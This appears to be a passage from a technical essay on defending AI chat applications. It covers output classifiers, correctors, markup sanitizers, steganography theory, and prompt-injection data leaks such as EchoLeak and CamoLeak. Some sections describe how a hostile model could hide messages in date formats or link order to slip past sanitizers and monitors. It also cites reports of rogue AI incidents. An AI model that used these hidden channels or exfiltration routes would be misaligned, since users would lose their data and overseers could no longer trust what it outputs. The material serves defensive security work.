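**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The combination works better than either part because the parts tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the designs. A serious bypass is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

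| Design | Refusals in ordinary use | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much more impressive. The lowest bypass rate is imprecise because it is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks that worked across all the questions for the two-classifier version,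 though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

An attacker can mislead either a classifier or a corrector, since both read the attacker's text. A misled classifier can only pass on the upstream model's answer unchanged or withhold it, while a misled corrector can add a link, change a name or insert a false claim.

Classifiers are also easier to use in a chat, because they can run while the answer is streaming and the application can discard the rest of the answer if they flag a problem. A corrector can't start until it has the text it will rewrite, and the user has to wait for it to finish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* makes the same point about paraphrasing, which can't run alongside the main model to hide its delay.

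A corrector is worth its risks when an answer is mostly useful, such as a long summary with one wrong date, because blocking the answer would also discard the useful parts. Weapons instructions usually contain little worth saving, so a classifier is the better choice for them.

### Why the markup sanitizer has to come last

A corrector's output is new text from a language model, and it needs the same treatment as the upstream model's output. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide for developers, shows the service returning the corrected answer as a plain string, which may contain Markdown or HTML. The condition for safety is therefore:

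**C(M(q, x, d)) contains nothing forbidden.**

Cleaning the corrector's input doesn't make its output safe to display, just as cleaning a diagram's description doesn't make the finished diagram safe. The corrector may copy a link or an image from a source document, or write one because of an injected instruction. It may also make a mistake, such as leaving a code block unclosed. The published evaluations of Aligner and Microsoft's production system did not measure whether the corrected text was safe to display.

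The last check should be an ordinary sanitizer with fixed rules, applied after the converter has produced HTML. It removes forbidden images regardless of why the corrector wrote them, and text in the answer can't change its rules. It can't detect that the corrector changed Kevin to Jane, because both are harmless strings. An application can limit such damage by keeping the original answer and replacing only the sentences the detector flagged. It can also mark the replacements, so a doctor reading the summary knows which name came from the correction.

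Even when the corrector handles one sentence at a time, the sanitizer has to run on the whole answer assembled so far, because the two parts of a reference-style link may arrive in different sentences.

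## When the model that writes the text is the adversary

An upstream model with aims of its own doesn't need prompt injection, because it writes the answer itself. It may also know how the sanitizer works. DOMPurify is open source, so a model trained on public code may have learned its rules. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defense works. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) trace this principle to Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher's security must depend on the key and not on keeping the method secret. Most sanitizers have no key, so they have to be safe even against a model that knows exactly how they work.

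For scripts and images, the safety condition doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a sanitizer that meets it for every input is safe with a hostile model too. But a sanitizer that fails only on rare inputs offers little protection against a model that can choose one.

The condition also doesn't stop a hostile author from hiding a message wherever the text leaves it a choice. In CamoLeak, GitHub had approved every image, and the order of the images carried the message. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how much a censor can do about this.

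### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard version of the question in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through the warden, who insists on being able to read everything. The warden also hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message, so the prisoners insist on a way to check that each message is genuine. Simmons asked whether they could still communicate secretly.

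He showed that they could, by using part of the check itself. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a later paper by Simmons, gives the result in bits. If a message carries r bits of authentication, a forger who guesses has one chance in 2ʳ of success. The sender can give up l of those bits to a hidden message, which leaves

**r − l bits of authentication**

With r = 20 and l = 8, a forger's chance of success rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096. The visible message doesn't change, and under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message may be as hard for the warden as breaking the cipher.

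According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the prison story was a ruse to interest academics in a classified problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms control treaties. A sensor was supposed to report, for instance, how many missiles there were but not where. Each country therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might hide forbidden data in a permitted report.

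The prisoners' problem applies to a chat application when a person or another program reads the displayed answer and knows what to look for. The upstream model is then the prisoner who writes, the sanitizer is the warden, and the reader is the accomplice. An attack that makes a browser run a script needs no accomplice, and the safety condition covers that case.

### Wardens who rewrite every message

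Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish passive wardens, who watch for hidden messages and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who try to remove them from everything that passes. Wartime and postal censors were often active wardens, deleting the X's that lovers put in their letters and moving the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

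The censor kept the meaning but changed the wording, which was apparently enough to spoil a code. An active warden can do this without knowing whether a message contains a code, because the warden rewrites innocent messages too. A classifier that only flags suspicious answers is more like a passive warden, because it has to recognize a coded answer to flag it.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block a hidden channel completely under two conditions. The warden must understand the medium as well as the prisoners do, and the content must be cleanly separable from details that can change without affecting it. The warden can then replace those details with noise. If the content and the details can't be cleanly separated, the warden can only reduce how much hidden information gets through.

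Noise can still be very effective against hidden messages that no secret key protects. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to ruin such a message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text around it. A text 100 times as long needs at most about ten times as many errors, so spreading the message over more text makes it more fragile. This result does not apply to parties who already share a key.

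A sender can adapt to a warden that always behaves the same way. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) discusses hidden channels that automatically adjust to get past new filters, and proposes wardens that also change their behavior.

### Two precedents from computer networks

Network engineers built active wardens for a different reason, to stop attackers from exploiting parser differentials. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered monitors that check the traffic entering an organization for attacks. Data travels in packets, and the monitor has to predict how the receiving computer will reassemble them.

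A network monitor can be wrong for three reasons. It may not handle everything the rules of the network allow. Different computers may resolve the same irregularity differently. And the monitor may be unable to determine whether a packet will reach its destination. A better monitor solves only the first problem, because the other two depend on facts that aren't in the traffic.

Some of the solutions that Handley and colleagues considered resemble those for HTML. An organization can run the monitor on every receiving computer, much as DOMPurify runs in the user's browser, but then it has to install and maintain all those copies. It can instead keep a database of how each computer behaves, which is like simulating every browser. The monitor can also follow every possible interpretation at once. This works if there are only a few, but n packets with two possible readings each can produce 2ⁿ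 combinations, which is more than a million for 20 packets.

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normalizer, which rewrites network traffic in transit so that only one reading is possible. For instance, if two copies of the same piece of data differ, the normalizer can overwrite the later copy with the earlier one, so it doesn't matter which copy the receiving computer would have used. The researchers identified more than 70 such corrections, and their test program processed 100,000 packets a second.

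Some corrections damage legitimate traffic. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many machines it can pass through, and when the counter is low, the monitor can't determine whether the packet will arrive. The normalizer can raise the counter, which most users won't notice, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low values. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site and warned that engineers tend to undervalue what their corrections break.

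The normalizer also has to store unfinished data, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. Because it sits in the traffic's path, it can respond by cutting off connections, whereas a monitor that only observes traffic lets it continue when the monitor is overwhelmed. Handley and colleagues acknowledge that neither device can do much about hidden messages if an attacker controls the computers at both ends.

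*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) introduced "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of accuracy that is good enough for the user but too low for a hidden message to survive. An active warden reduces all traffic to that level. In a description of the project, Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts this with the usual practice of responding after an attack is detected, when the damage may already have happened.

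How well a warden can block hidden messages depends on the medium. No specification lists which details of a picture matter, so the warden can add noise only up to the point where people would notice. The same noise would break a network protocol, in which each field has a strict meaning, but the warden can use the protocol's specification to identify the details the receiver needs. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate some hidden channels in protocols, and they built one that did.

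A chat answer contains both kinds of material. Its markup has a specification, while its prose depends on what a reader would miss.

### One date and eight ways to write it

Suppose an answer contains the date 5 March 2026. The model could put the day or the month first, write the month in full or shorten it to "Mar", and write the day as "5" or "05". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to write one date. A bit is a choice between two options, so the format gives the model

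**log₂ 8 = 3 bits of free choice**

A model that can write the same date in eight formats can encode up to three bits in its choice. If the sanitizer rewrites all eight as 2026-03-05, it removes those bits without having to detect whether they carried a message. In an answer with ten dates, it reduces more than a billion possible combinations of formats to one. These figures are upper limits, since a model that kept changing its date format would look odd.

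Now suppose that the user wants a date for a meeting and four days would suit equally well. The model can choose one of four days and one of eight formats:

**log₂ (4 × 8) = 2 + 3 = 5 bits**

The canonical form again removes three. The other two are in the choice of day, which is what the user asked for, so the sanitizer could remove them only by choosing the day itself. If the user had asked for the date of a past election, the model would have had no such freedom, because only one date is correct and a checker could look it up.

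The same reasoning applies to the rest of an answer:

| What the model can choose | Can a fixed rule remove the choice? | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| How to write a link in Markdown | Yes | Nothing visible |
| How to write a date | Yes, if the date is unambiguous | A format they needed |
| Which of two synonyms to use | Only in part | Tone or a fine distinction |
| Which of several good answers to give | No | The answer |

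Converting links to a canonical form also helps against ordinary attackers. If Microsoft had converted every link to the inline notation before filtering Copilot's answers, EchoLeak's reference-style links would not have got past the filter, provided the converter recognized all the notations.

Even changing a format isn't always safe. The date 03/05/2026 is 5 March in the United States and 3 May in Britain, so a sanitizer that guesses may change the meaning. Someone who asks how Americans write dates needs the American format, and a programming example may stop working if the sanitizer changes a date inside it. Some people need these details even though most don't, just as traceroute needs low counters.

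Prose is harder to sanitize because no specification lists which sentences mean the same thing. Anderson and Petitcolas call a group of interchangeable texts an equivalence class, from which a warden could always pick the same member. A corrector model could attempt this by rephrasing every answer, but it would have to judge which differences matter, such as the difference between "may" and "should" to a doctor. Even a corrector that rephrased well would have to leave the answer's meaning unchanged.

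### What the theorems about filters prove

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. Their first argument against semantic filters uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no program can correctly judge whether every possible program's behaviour is acceptable, unless all behaviour is acceptable or none is, so a perfect malware filter is impossible. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

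Their second result covers texts of limited length. It has three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its output.
2. If a text is forbidden, a transformed version is also forbidden whenever the reader can reverse the transformation.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the reader can reverse.

Suppose the filter allows text a and forbids text b. Some reversible transformation turns b into a, and the reader may know that transformation. By the second assumption, the filter must then forbid a as well. The same argument applies to every allowed text, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid all of them.

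This proof is valid, but it depends mostly on the second assumption, which makes "good morning" forbidden because the words could stand for something else in a code the reader might have. Few people who run a filter need a standard that strict. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that models often failed to follow complicated instructions, although access to other software could help them, and that an attacker may not know which texts the filter allows. The result doesn't apply to filters that consider the prompt together with the answer, or to methods that examine the model's internal workings.

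The theorem also treats a leak as all or nothing, but a defender can limit how much leaks. If a filter allows only k different answers, each answer conveys at most log₂ k bits. With two permitted answers, the limit is one bit per answer, so leaking a page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each would take at least 24,000 answers. Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only a small set of approved templates, which amounts to a canonical form for the whole answer. They expect this to make coded answers very unlikely to succeed, but the filter would also reject many harmless answers.

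*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that nobody trusts, rather than an obedient model with an adversarial user. Its proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

Given that assumption, they prove that for every model M there is another model M′, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but can't be distinguished from outputs of M by any efficient filter, even one with more computing time than the model. The harm depends on the solution to a puzzle concealed in the output, and the filter can't solve it in time.

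The theorem shows that such a model and such a measure of harm can exist. Ball and colleagues constructed both for the proof, and they concede that their models behave in a contrived way. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that stole more than $60 million. This history is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch every kind of harm, though it isn't evidence that any model in use resembles M′.

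The filter in this theorem can only accept or reject an answer. Ball and colleagues have another theorem about filters that rewrite prompts. Neither theorem settles what an active warden could achieve by rewriting the output of M′.

Display sanitizers mostly avoid these limits because they enforce syntactic rules. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A program can easily check whether a page tree contains a script or an externally hosted image. The hard part has been parsing the page into the same tree that the browser builds, and neither paper shows that this is impossible. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when an application deliberately runs a model's programs, as ChatGPT's previews do. A sandbox is then a better defence than a filter, because it limits what any program can do. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend access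 controls, which restrict the actions that untrusted text can trigger.

### Whether a model has attacked a display sanitizer

None of the published attacks from EchoLeak to ReLeak shows a model deliberately attacking a display sanitizer. In each, people devised the attack and the model followed their instructions. AI agents helped develop ReLeak, but researchers directed them. It is uncertain whether such a case exists elsewhere in the public record.

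Models have misbehaved in other ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and notes that the public accounts often contain very little information. Such a catalogue could easily miss an attempt to get past a sanitizer.

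Such an attempt would also be hard to identify from the output alone, because a strange link looks the same to the sanitizer whether the model made a mistake, copied an attacker's text or wrote the link on purpose.

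## What the cases share and which designs hold up

The table compares the main cases, including whether the harm survived the cleaning or the cleaning created it.

| Case | What the sanitizer inspected | What the consumer did | Survived or created | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMPurify, 2019 and 2020 | The tree from a first parse | Parsed the cleaned text again and built a different tree | Created | A check that each element belongs in its namespace |
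| Server-side sanitizers, 2024 | A tree from the sanitizer's own parser | Built a different tree | Mostly survived, sometimes created | Escaping all text, and repairs to individual parsers |
| Handwritten filters that delete tags, 2022 | Text matching a list of forbidden strings | Parsed a tag that the deletions had joined together | Created | A library with a real HTML parser (recommended) |
| EchoLeak | Inline Markdown links | Also followed reference-style links and images | Survived | A change on Microsoft's servers |
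| SearchLeak | The finished answer | Loaded an image while the answer was still arriving | Survived | A change by Microsoft, details unpublished |
| CamoLeak | Each image address separately | Requested approved images in an order that spelled out private text | Survived | No images in the chat |
| Two customer chats tested by Escape | Addresses in links, images and frames | Parsed a whole document inside an attribute | Survived | No raw HTML, or a sanitizer after the plugin that parses it (recommended) |
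| ChatGPT preview with a popup | Calls to the preview's own popup function | Opened a popup through another frame's function | Survived | A change on OpenAI's servers |
| ChatGPT preview with a graph | Nothing | Inserted HTML from a frame's message into the main page | Survived | A change by OpenAI, details unpublished |
| Claude Code in a terminal, 2025 | Nothing | Obeyed codes that hid a line from the user | Survived | A visible sign in place of each escape character (recommended) |

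The DOMPurify bypasses count as created because a browser would have built a harmless tree from the attacker's original text, and only the cleaned version was dangerous.

### Where the checks went wrong

In several of these cases, the sanitizer correctly judged what it examined. DOMPurify's tree was harmless, the finished answer in SearchLeak showed the image tag as text, and every image in CamoLeak had a genuine signature. But the browser acted on something else, such as the tree from a second parse or an unfinished version of the answer. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the filter missed links in the text it examined.

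In every case where cleaning created the harm, the sanitizer produced a script. A script needs exact syntax, which a sanitizer can assemble by accident when it deletes or rearranges text. The leaks from Copilot instead used image tags that worked as intended, by making the browser load an image. Even a sanitizer with a perfect parser will approve such a tag unless a rule restricts where images may come from, and CamoLeak got past a rule of that kind.

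Developers therefore have to make sure that the browser displays exactly what the sanitizer checked and, separately, limit the requests that a displayed answer can cause. Most available designs do only one of these.

### Plain text and syntax trees

Plain text does both, because an escaped answer contains no markup for the browser to act on. Klein and Johns call escaping the safe choice whenever a site doesn't want its users to influence the markup at all. Escaping also removes headings, tables and clickable links, which matters much more in a long technical answer than in a short support one.

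Vendors have often moved part of the way towards plain text to stop a leak. GitHub removed images from Copilot Chat, and Amazon stopped rendering links in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). The paper also describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows how links can leak data. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data was sent when the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

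Plain text is also a good fallback when a Markdown converter fails. *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, a developer guide from the content management system TYPO3, points out that a converter can stop with an error on malformed input. An unhandled error may crash the application, which gives an attacker a way to take the page down, and printing the original text instead may let live HTML through. The guide's example program escapes the answer whenever the converter fails, so it displays as plain text.

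An application can keep most formatting by parsing the Markdown into a syntax tree of paragraphs, links and tables, then creating a page element for each item without writing an HTML string. The browser has no string to parse, so it can't repair or move anything. The application also checks the same tree that it displays, so a link filter built this way would have caught EchoLeak's reference-style links.

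React-markdown works like this unless a developer adds a plugin for raw HTML, as in both of the chats that Escape tested. The design's main drawback is that it excludes raw HTML and any add-on that produces HTML, such as a tool for drawing diagrams. Developers have to handle each such add-on separately or do without it.

A syntax tree can still contain a dangerous address, so TYPO3's guide recommends accepting only full web addresses and paths within the site. It applies the same rule to addresses that the application adds itself, such as a list of sources below the answer, because these never pass through the converter.

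### The browser's built-in sanitizer

Applications that have to accept HTML can now use the browser's own `setHTML` method, which sanitizes a string and inserts the result into the page.

The reasons for the API's design appear in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, a December 2025 post on the blog of Frederik Braun, who manages Mozilla's application security team for Firefox. Besides DOMPurify's usual round trip, the post describes a second mismatch: the library parses the text without knowing which element will contain it, while the browser parses the cleaned string as the contents of a particular element.

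Braun originally wanted to build the same kind of function into the browser, one that would return a cleaned string, but it never shipped. `setHTML` parses the text once, in the context of the element where the content will go, then cleans the tree and inserts it. The safety condition's string y doesn't exist here, because the browser displays the cleaned tree t itself. The method returns nothing, so a developer can't put the cleaned text in a wrapper that changes its meaning.

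The setHTML method always removes scripts, frames, embedded objects and event handlers, even if the developer's settings allow them, according to Digital Matters' *setHTML and the HTML Sanitizer API* (2026). Its default settings are stricter. In the example in Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), the browser keeps a heading but removes the image inside it.

That default would stop a leak through an ordinary image, but only as a side effect. A chat application that displays pictures has to allow images in its settings, and `setHTML` then doesn't restrict which server they come from. `setHTML` also keeps ordinary links, including whatever the model has written into their addresses.

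Firefox shipped the finished standard first, in version 148 in February 2026. Chrome and Edge followed in version 146, according to web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* (2026). Safari still lacked the method in November, as Digital Matters reports, so a site with Safari users needs a fallback such as DOMPurify, preferably set to return a tree. Few sites use that setting, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome’s Sanitizer API* (2026).

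Searchlight Cyber's article also describes two ways to get a script past `setHTML` in Chrome 146, both of which needed a click from the user. In one, the sanitizer compared an attribute's name with fixed strings, while the code that animates drawings parsed the name more loosely. In the other, the sanitizer skipped certain addresses because they were invalid, and the browser later rewrote them into valid ones. Both are parser differentials between two parts of the same browser. Chrome's developers fixed the first by making the sanitizer use the animation code's parser. Both fixes reached users in Chrome 147 on April 7, 2026.

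These bugs are less serious than DOMPurify's round trip. Under the specification, no setting may let a script through, so each bypass is a bug that browser makers can fix. Klein and Johns add that browsers update automatically, while a website's copy of a library stays out of date until someone replaces it.

### Trusted Types and a CSP without relays

A page may sanitize the model's answer in one place and insert it unsanitized in another, perhaps in a feature that a different team added later. Trusted Types, a browser setting, guards against this. When a site turns it on, the browser rejects ordinary strings in `innerHTML` and similar places and accepts only special objects, which developers create through functions called policies. A reviewer can then examine a few policies instead of searching the whole program for unsafe insertions.

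Trusted Types has broader support than `setHTML`. In *Intent to ship*, a message to Firefox's developers, Wang (2025) lists Chromium 83 and Safari 26 as already supporting it and proposes turning it on in Firefox 148. MDN's *Window* reports that Trusted Types has worked in the latest version of every major browser since February 2026. According to Mozilla, a strict site can use it to allow `setHTML` and block the unsafe ways of inserting HTML, often without a complicated policy.

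The protection Trusted Types gives depends on the policies. Klein and Johns cite a Google report on adopting Trusted Types, in which bugs in HTML sanitizers caused more than half of the XSS flaws traced in browser code. A policy that calls a faulty sanitizer has the same flaws. A policy can also return its input unchanged, much like MathLive's function in ChatGPT, and the browser then accepts everything. Adopting Trusted Types also takes work, because older code and outside libraries often insert plain strings and stop working when a site enforces the setting.

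If a sanitizer fails, a Content Security Policy (CSP) is the next barrier. For scripts, Klein and Johns recommend a nonce, a random value that the server puts into the policy and into each of the site's own script tags. The browser then blocks inline event handlers and any inline script without the nonce. This would stop most XSS, but it fails if a site puts the attacker's text inside one of its own scripts.

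The image policy must not list any relay like those in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The safest policy allows only one domain, which holds the application's own stored files. An image proxy on that domain would make the leak possible again, unless it refused any address the model had written.

A policy this strict is hard to maintain. Mozilla, which began work on CSP in 2009, says too few sites adopted it because it requires large changes to existing websites and continuous review by experts. Third-party code is a frequent obstacle because much of it relies on inline scripts. A chat application built from scratch can avoid some of these problems, but it still has to give up external images.

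### Frames that confine a page

The alternative to sanitizing a working web page, such as a ChatGPT preview, is to run it in a sandboxed frame on a separate origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port that browsers use to keep sites apart.

How strict the frame is depends on what the page has to do. A TYPO3 extension called nr-llm shows HTML from a model only in a frame with an empty `sandbox` attribute, which blocks scripts, forms and any access to the surrounding site. This suits a static page. ChatGPT's previews have to run scripts, and of the two published attacks on them, one used a popup and the other used a message to the main page, both of which the design still allowed.

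The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes the message flaw as "P1", a label security teams usually keep for the most urgent bugs. O'Shei's *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed it two days after disclosure, and warns that any library on the main page that listens for messages from frames can give attackers a way in. Separate origins are still worth having, because without them the preview's scripts could have read the user's conversations directly. But the developer has to treat everything that crosses the boundary between origins as untrusted, including messages.

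Even the strictest sandbox lets a frame load images, so the frame needs its own CSP to prevent leaks. The extra domain and message-passing code also add work that isn't worth it for an ordinary chat answer.

### Fixed fields in place of markup

A developer can also stop the model from writing markup. Suppose a shop's assistant answers questions about orders. The model fills in an order number, a status and a short note, and the application puts them into a template that its programmers wrote. The application accepts the status only if it is one of four values, and it displays the note as escaped text.

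The same method works for links. The model gives the number of a document from a list, and the application looks up the address, so the model can't write private text into it. The choice of document can still carry information, about 10 bits for a list of 1,000, but an outsider learns it only by seeing which document the user opens.

This design is supported more by reasoning than by published tests, and structured output is not a defence by itself. In El Yadini's attack, asking for raw JSON, a common format for structured data, made the assistant reveal its internal records. In El Yadini's reconstruction, the server returned whatever the model wrote, so the model decided on the fields. An application with fixed fields checks the answer against its own list and rejects or ignores anything else.

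Fixed fields are less flexible than free text. They suit order tracking, bookings and search results, but not an assistant that explains a legal document or compares three holiday plans. The developer could add a large free-text field for those tasks, but that field would need one of the other designs.

### Should the server or the browser sanitize?

Sonar argues that sanitizing HTML on a server is bound to fail, because the server can't know how the victim's browser will parse the text. Most of the PHP sanitizers Sonar examined used PHP's built-in parser, which followed the outdated HTML 4 standard and so misread features that had changed in HTML5. PHP's maintainers responded in October 2023 by adding a warning to the documentation against using that parser for sanitizing. A modern parser would remove those mistakes, but users' browsers would still differ.

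Klein and Johns reach a similar conclusion and add that sanitizers on servers go out of date. The maintainer of Bleach, a sanitizer for Python, gave up on it because it depended on a parser that nobody maintained. Digital Matters notes that a script in the page may also fetch text separately and insert it without passing it through the server's sanitizer.

Converting Markdown on the server has advantages that Sonar's argument leaves out. TYPO3 recommends it for model output on public pages, because the finished HTML works without JavaScript, can be cached and is the same for every visitor. Developers following TYPO3's method have to configure the converter, league/commonmark, to discard raw HTML and script URLs, because it allows both by default.

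A converter with these settings has a much easier task than the sanitizers that Klein and Johns bypassed. Those sanitizers had to parse HTML from outsiders and preserve the harmless parts, while the converter keeps no HTML from its input and writes only its own tags. Sonar's objection is therefore convincing for HTML from outsiders but much weaker for Markdown answers, which rarely need raw HTML.

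For an interactive chat, the final check is better done in the browser, which has the parser that will render the output and can avoid a second parse with `setHTML`. For cached pages and email, the server has to sanitize, and it should permit as little markup as possible. An application can also sanitize in both places. If the server's sanitizer creates something harmful, as happened with DOMPurify and jsdom, the browser's check can still remove it.

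### Filter the answer or remove the data?

El Yadini tried more than 200 times to make the support assistant leak. The first 129 attempts, which used various questions about the assistant itself, all failed. El Yadini then switched to requesting a format, and the first leak came at attempt 131. El Yadini calls filtering the output "the only fix that holds".

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, puts little trust in filters that try to recognize attacks. Vendors often advertise that their protective software catches 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so Willison advises against combining all three.

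The arithmetic supports this. If a filter stops each attempt with a probability of 95%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64**

With 200 attempts, about as many as El Yadini made, success against a probabilistic filter is almost certain. A rule that removes every external image doesn't get weaker with repeated attempts, provided it detects every image. It also blocks a route by which data can leave, so it fits both Willison's advice and El Yadini's. According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of the known leaks by blocking the route the data had taken.

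Willison and El Yadini also have different attackers in mind. Willison worries about an outsider who needs some way to get the data out. El Yadini's attacker was the user, who could read the answer directly, so closing outside channels would not have helped.

Removing the data would have helped in both situations. The support assistant could retrieve procedures written for staff, and a customer can't extract a document the assistant can't access, so El Yadini's "only" is too strong. Removal also works however the model phrases or encodes its answer, whereas a filter that searches for private text can miss a translation or a code like the one in CamoLeak.

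Its drawback is that many assistants need private data to be useful, as an email assistant needs the mailbox. The reasonable order is to remove the data the task doesn't need, close the outside channels it doesn't need, and filter the answer for the rest. Willison points out that users who connect tools from different vendors can't rely on any one vendor to do this, because each tool may supply a different part of the dangerous combination.

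### One answer through a pipeline

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant about visiting a museum, and the model writes this harmless answer:

```
Read the [visitor guide][1] before you go.

![Floor plan](https://museum.example/plan.png)

| Day | Opens |
|---|---|
| Saturday | 10:00 |

[1]: https://museum.example/guide
```

An application that runs in the browser could process it in these steps:

1. The application collects the pieces of the answer as they arrive and runs steps 2 to 4 on the whole text so far. It never puts the raw text on the page, so the browser can't load the image early.
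2. A Markdown parser, with raw HTML switched off, turns the text into a syntax tree. The tree contains a link, an image and a table. The link now has its address attached, so it makes no difference that the model used the reference style. Nothing later in the process interprets the text as Markdown again.
3. The application compares the tree with a list of permitted items. The table passes, and so does the link, because its address is an ordinary web address. The image is on an outside server, so the application replaces it with a link labelled "Floor plan". After this step, nothing in the tree makes the browser contact an outside server by itself.
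4. The application writes the tree out as HTML and gives it to `setHTML`, with settings that allow only paragraphs, links and tables. This guarantees that the answer adds no script to the page, even if the converter made a mistake, as long as the browser's sanitizer has no bug. In Safari, DOMPurify does this job and returns a tree.

Two browser settings protect the page around the answer. Trusted Types prevents other code, such as a "copy" button added later, from inserting the answer as an unchecked string. The CSP allows images only from a domain that hosts the application's own files and no relay. If step 3 had missed the image, the browser would have blocked the request.

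The user sees the sentence, the table and two links, and has to click to see the floor plan. To prevent a leak through such a click, the application would need another check, such as OpenAI's test of whether the address was public before the conversation.

If the user has the answer sent by email, the server has to repeat steps 2 and 3 and write the HTML itself. `setHTML`, Trusted Types and the chat page's CSP don't protect the message in the recipient's email program, so the server should send only text, simple tables and links.
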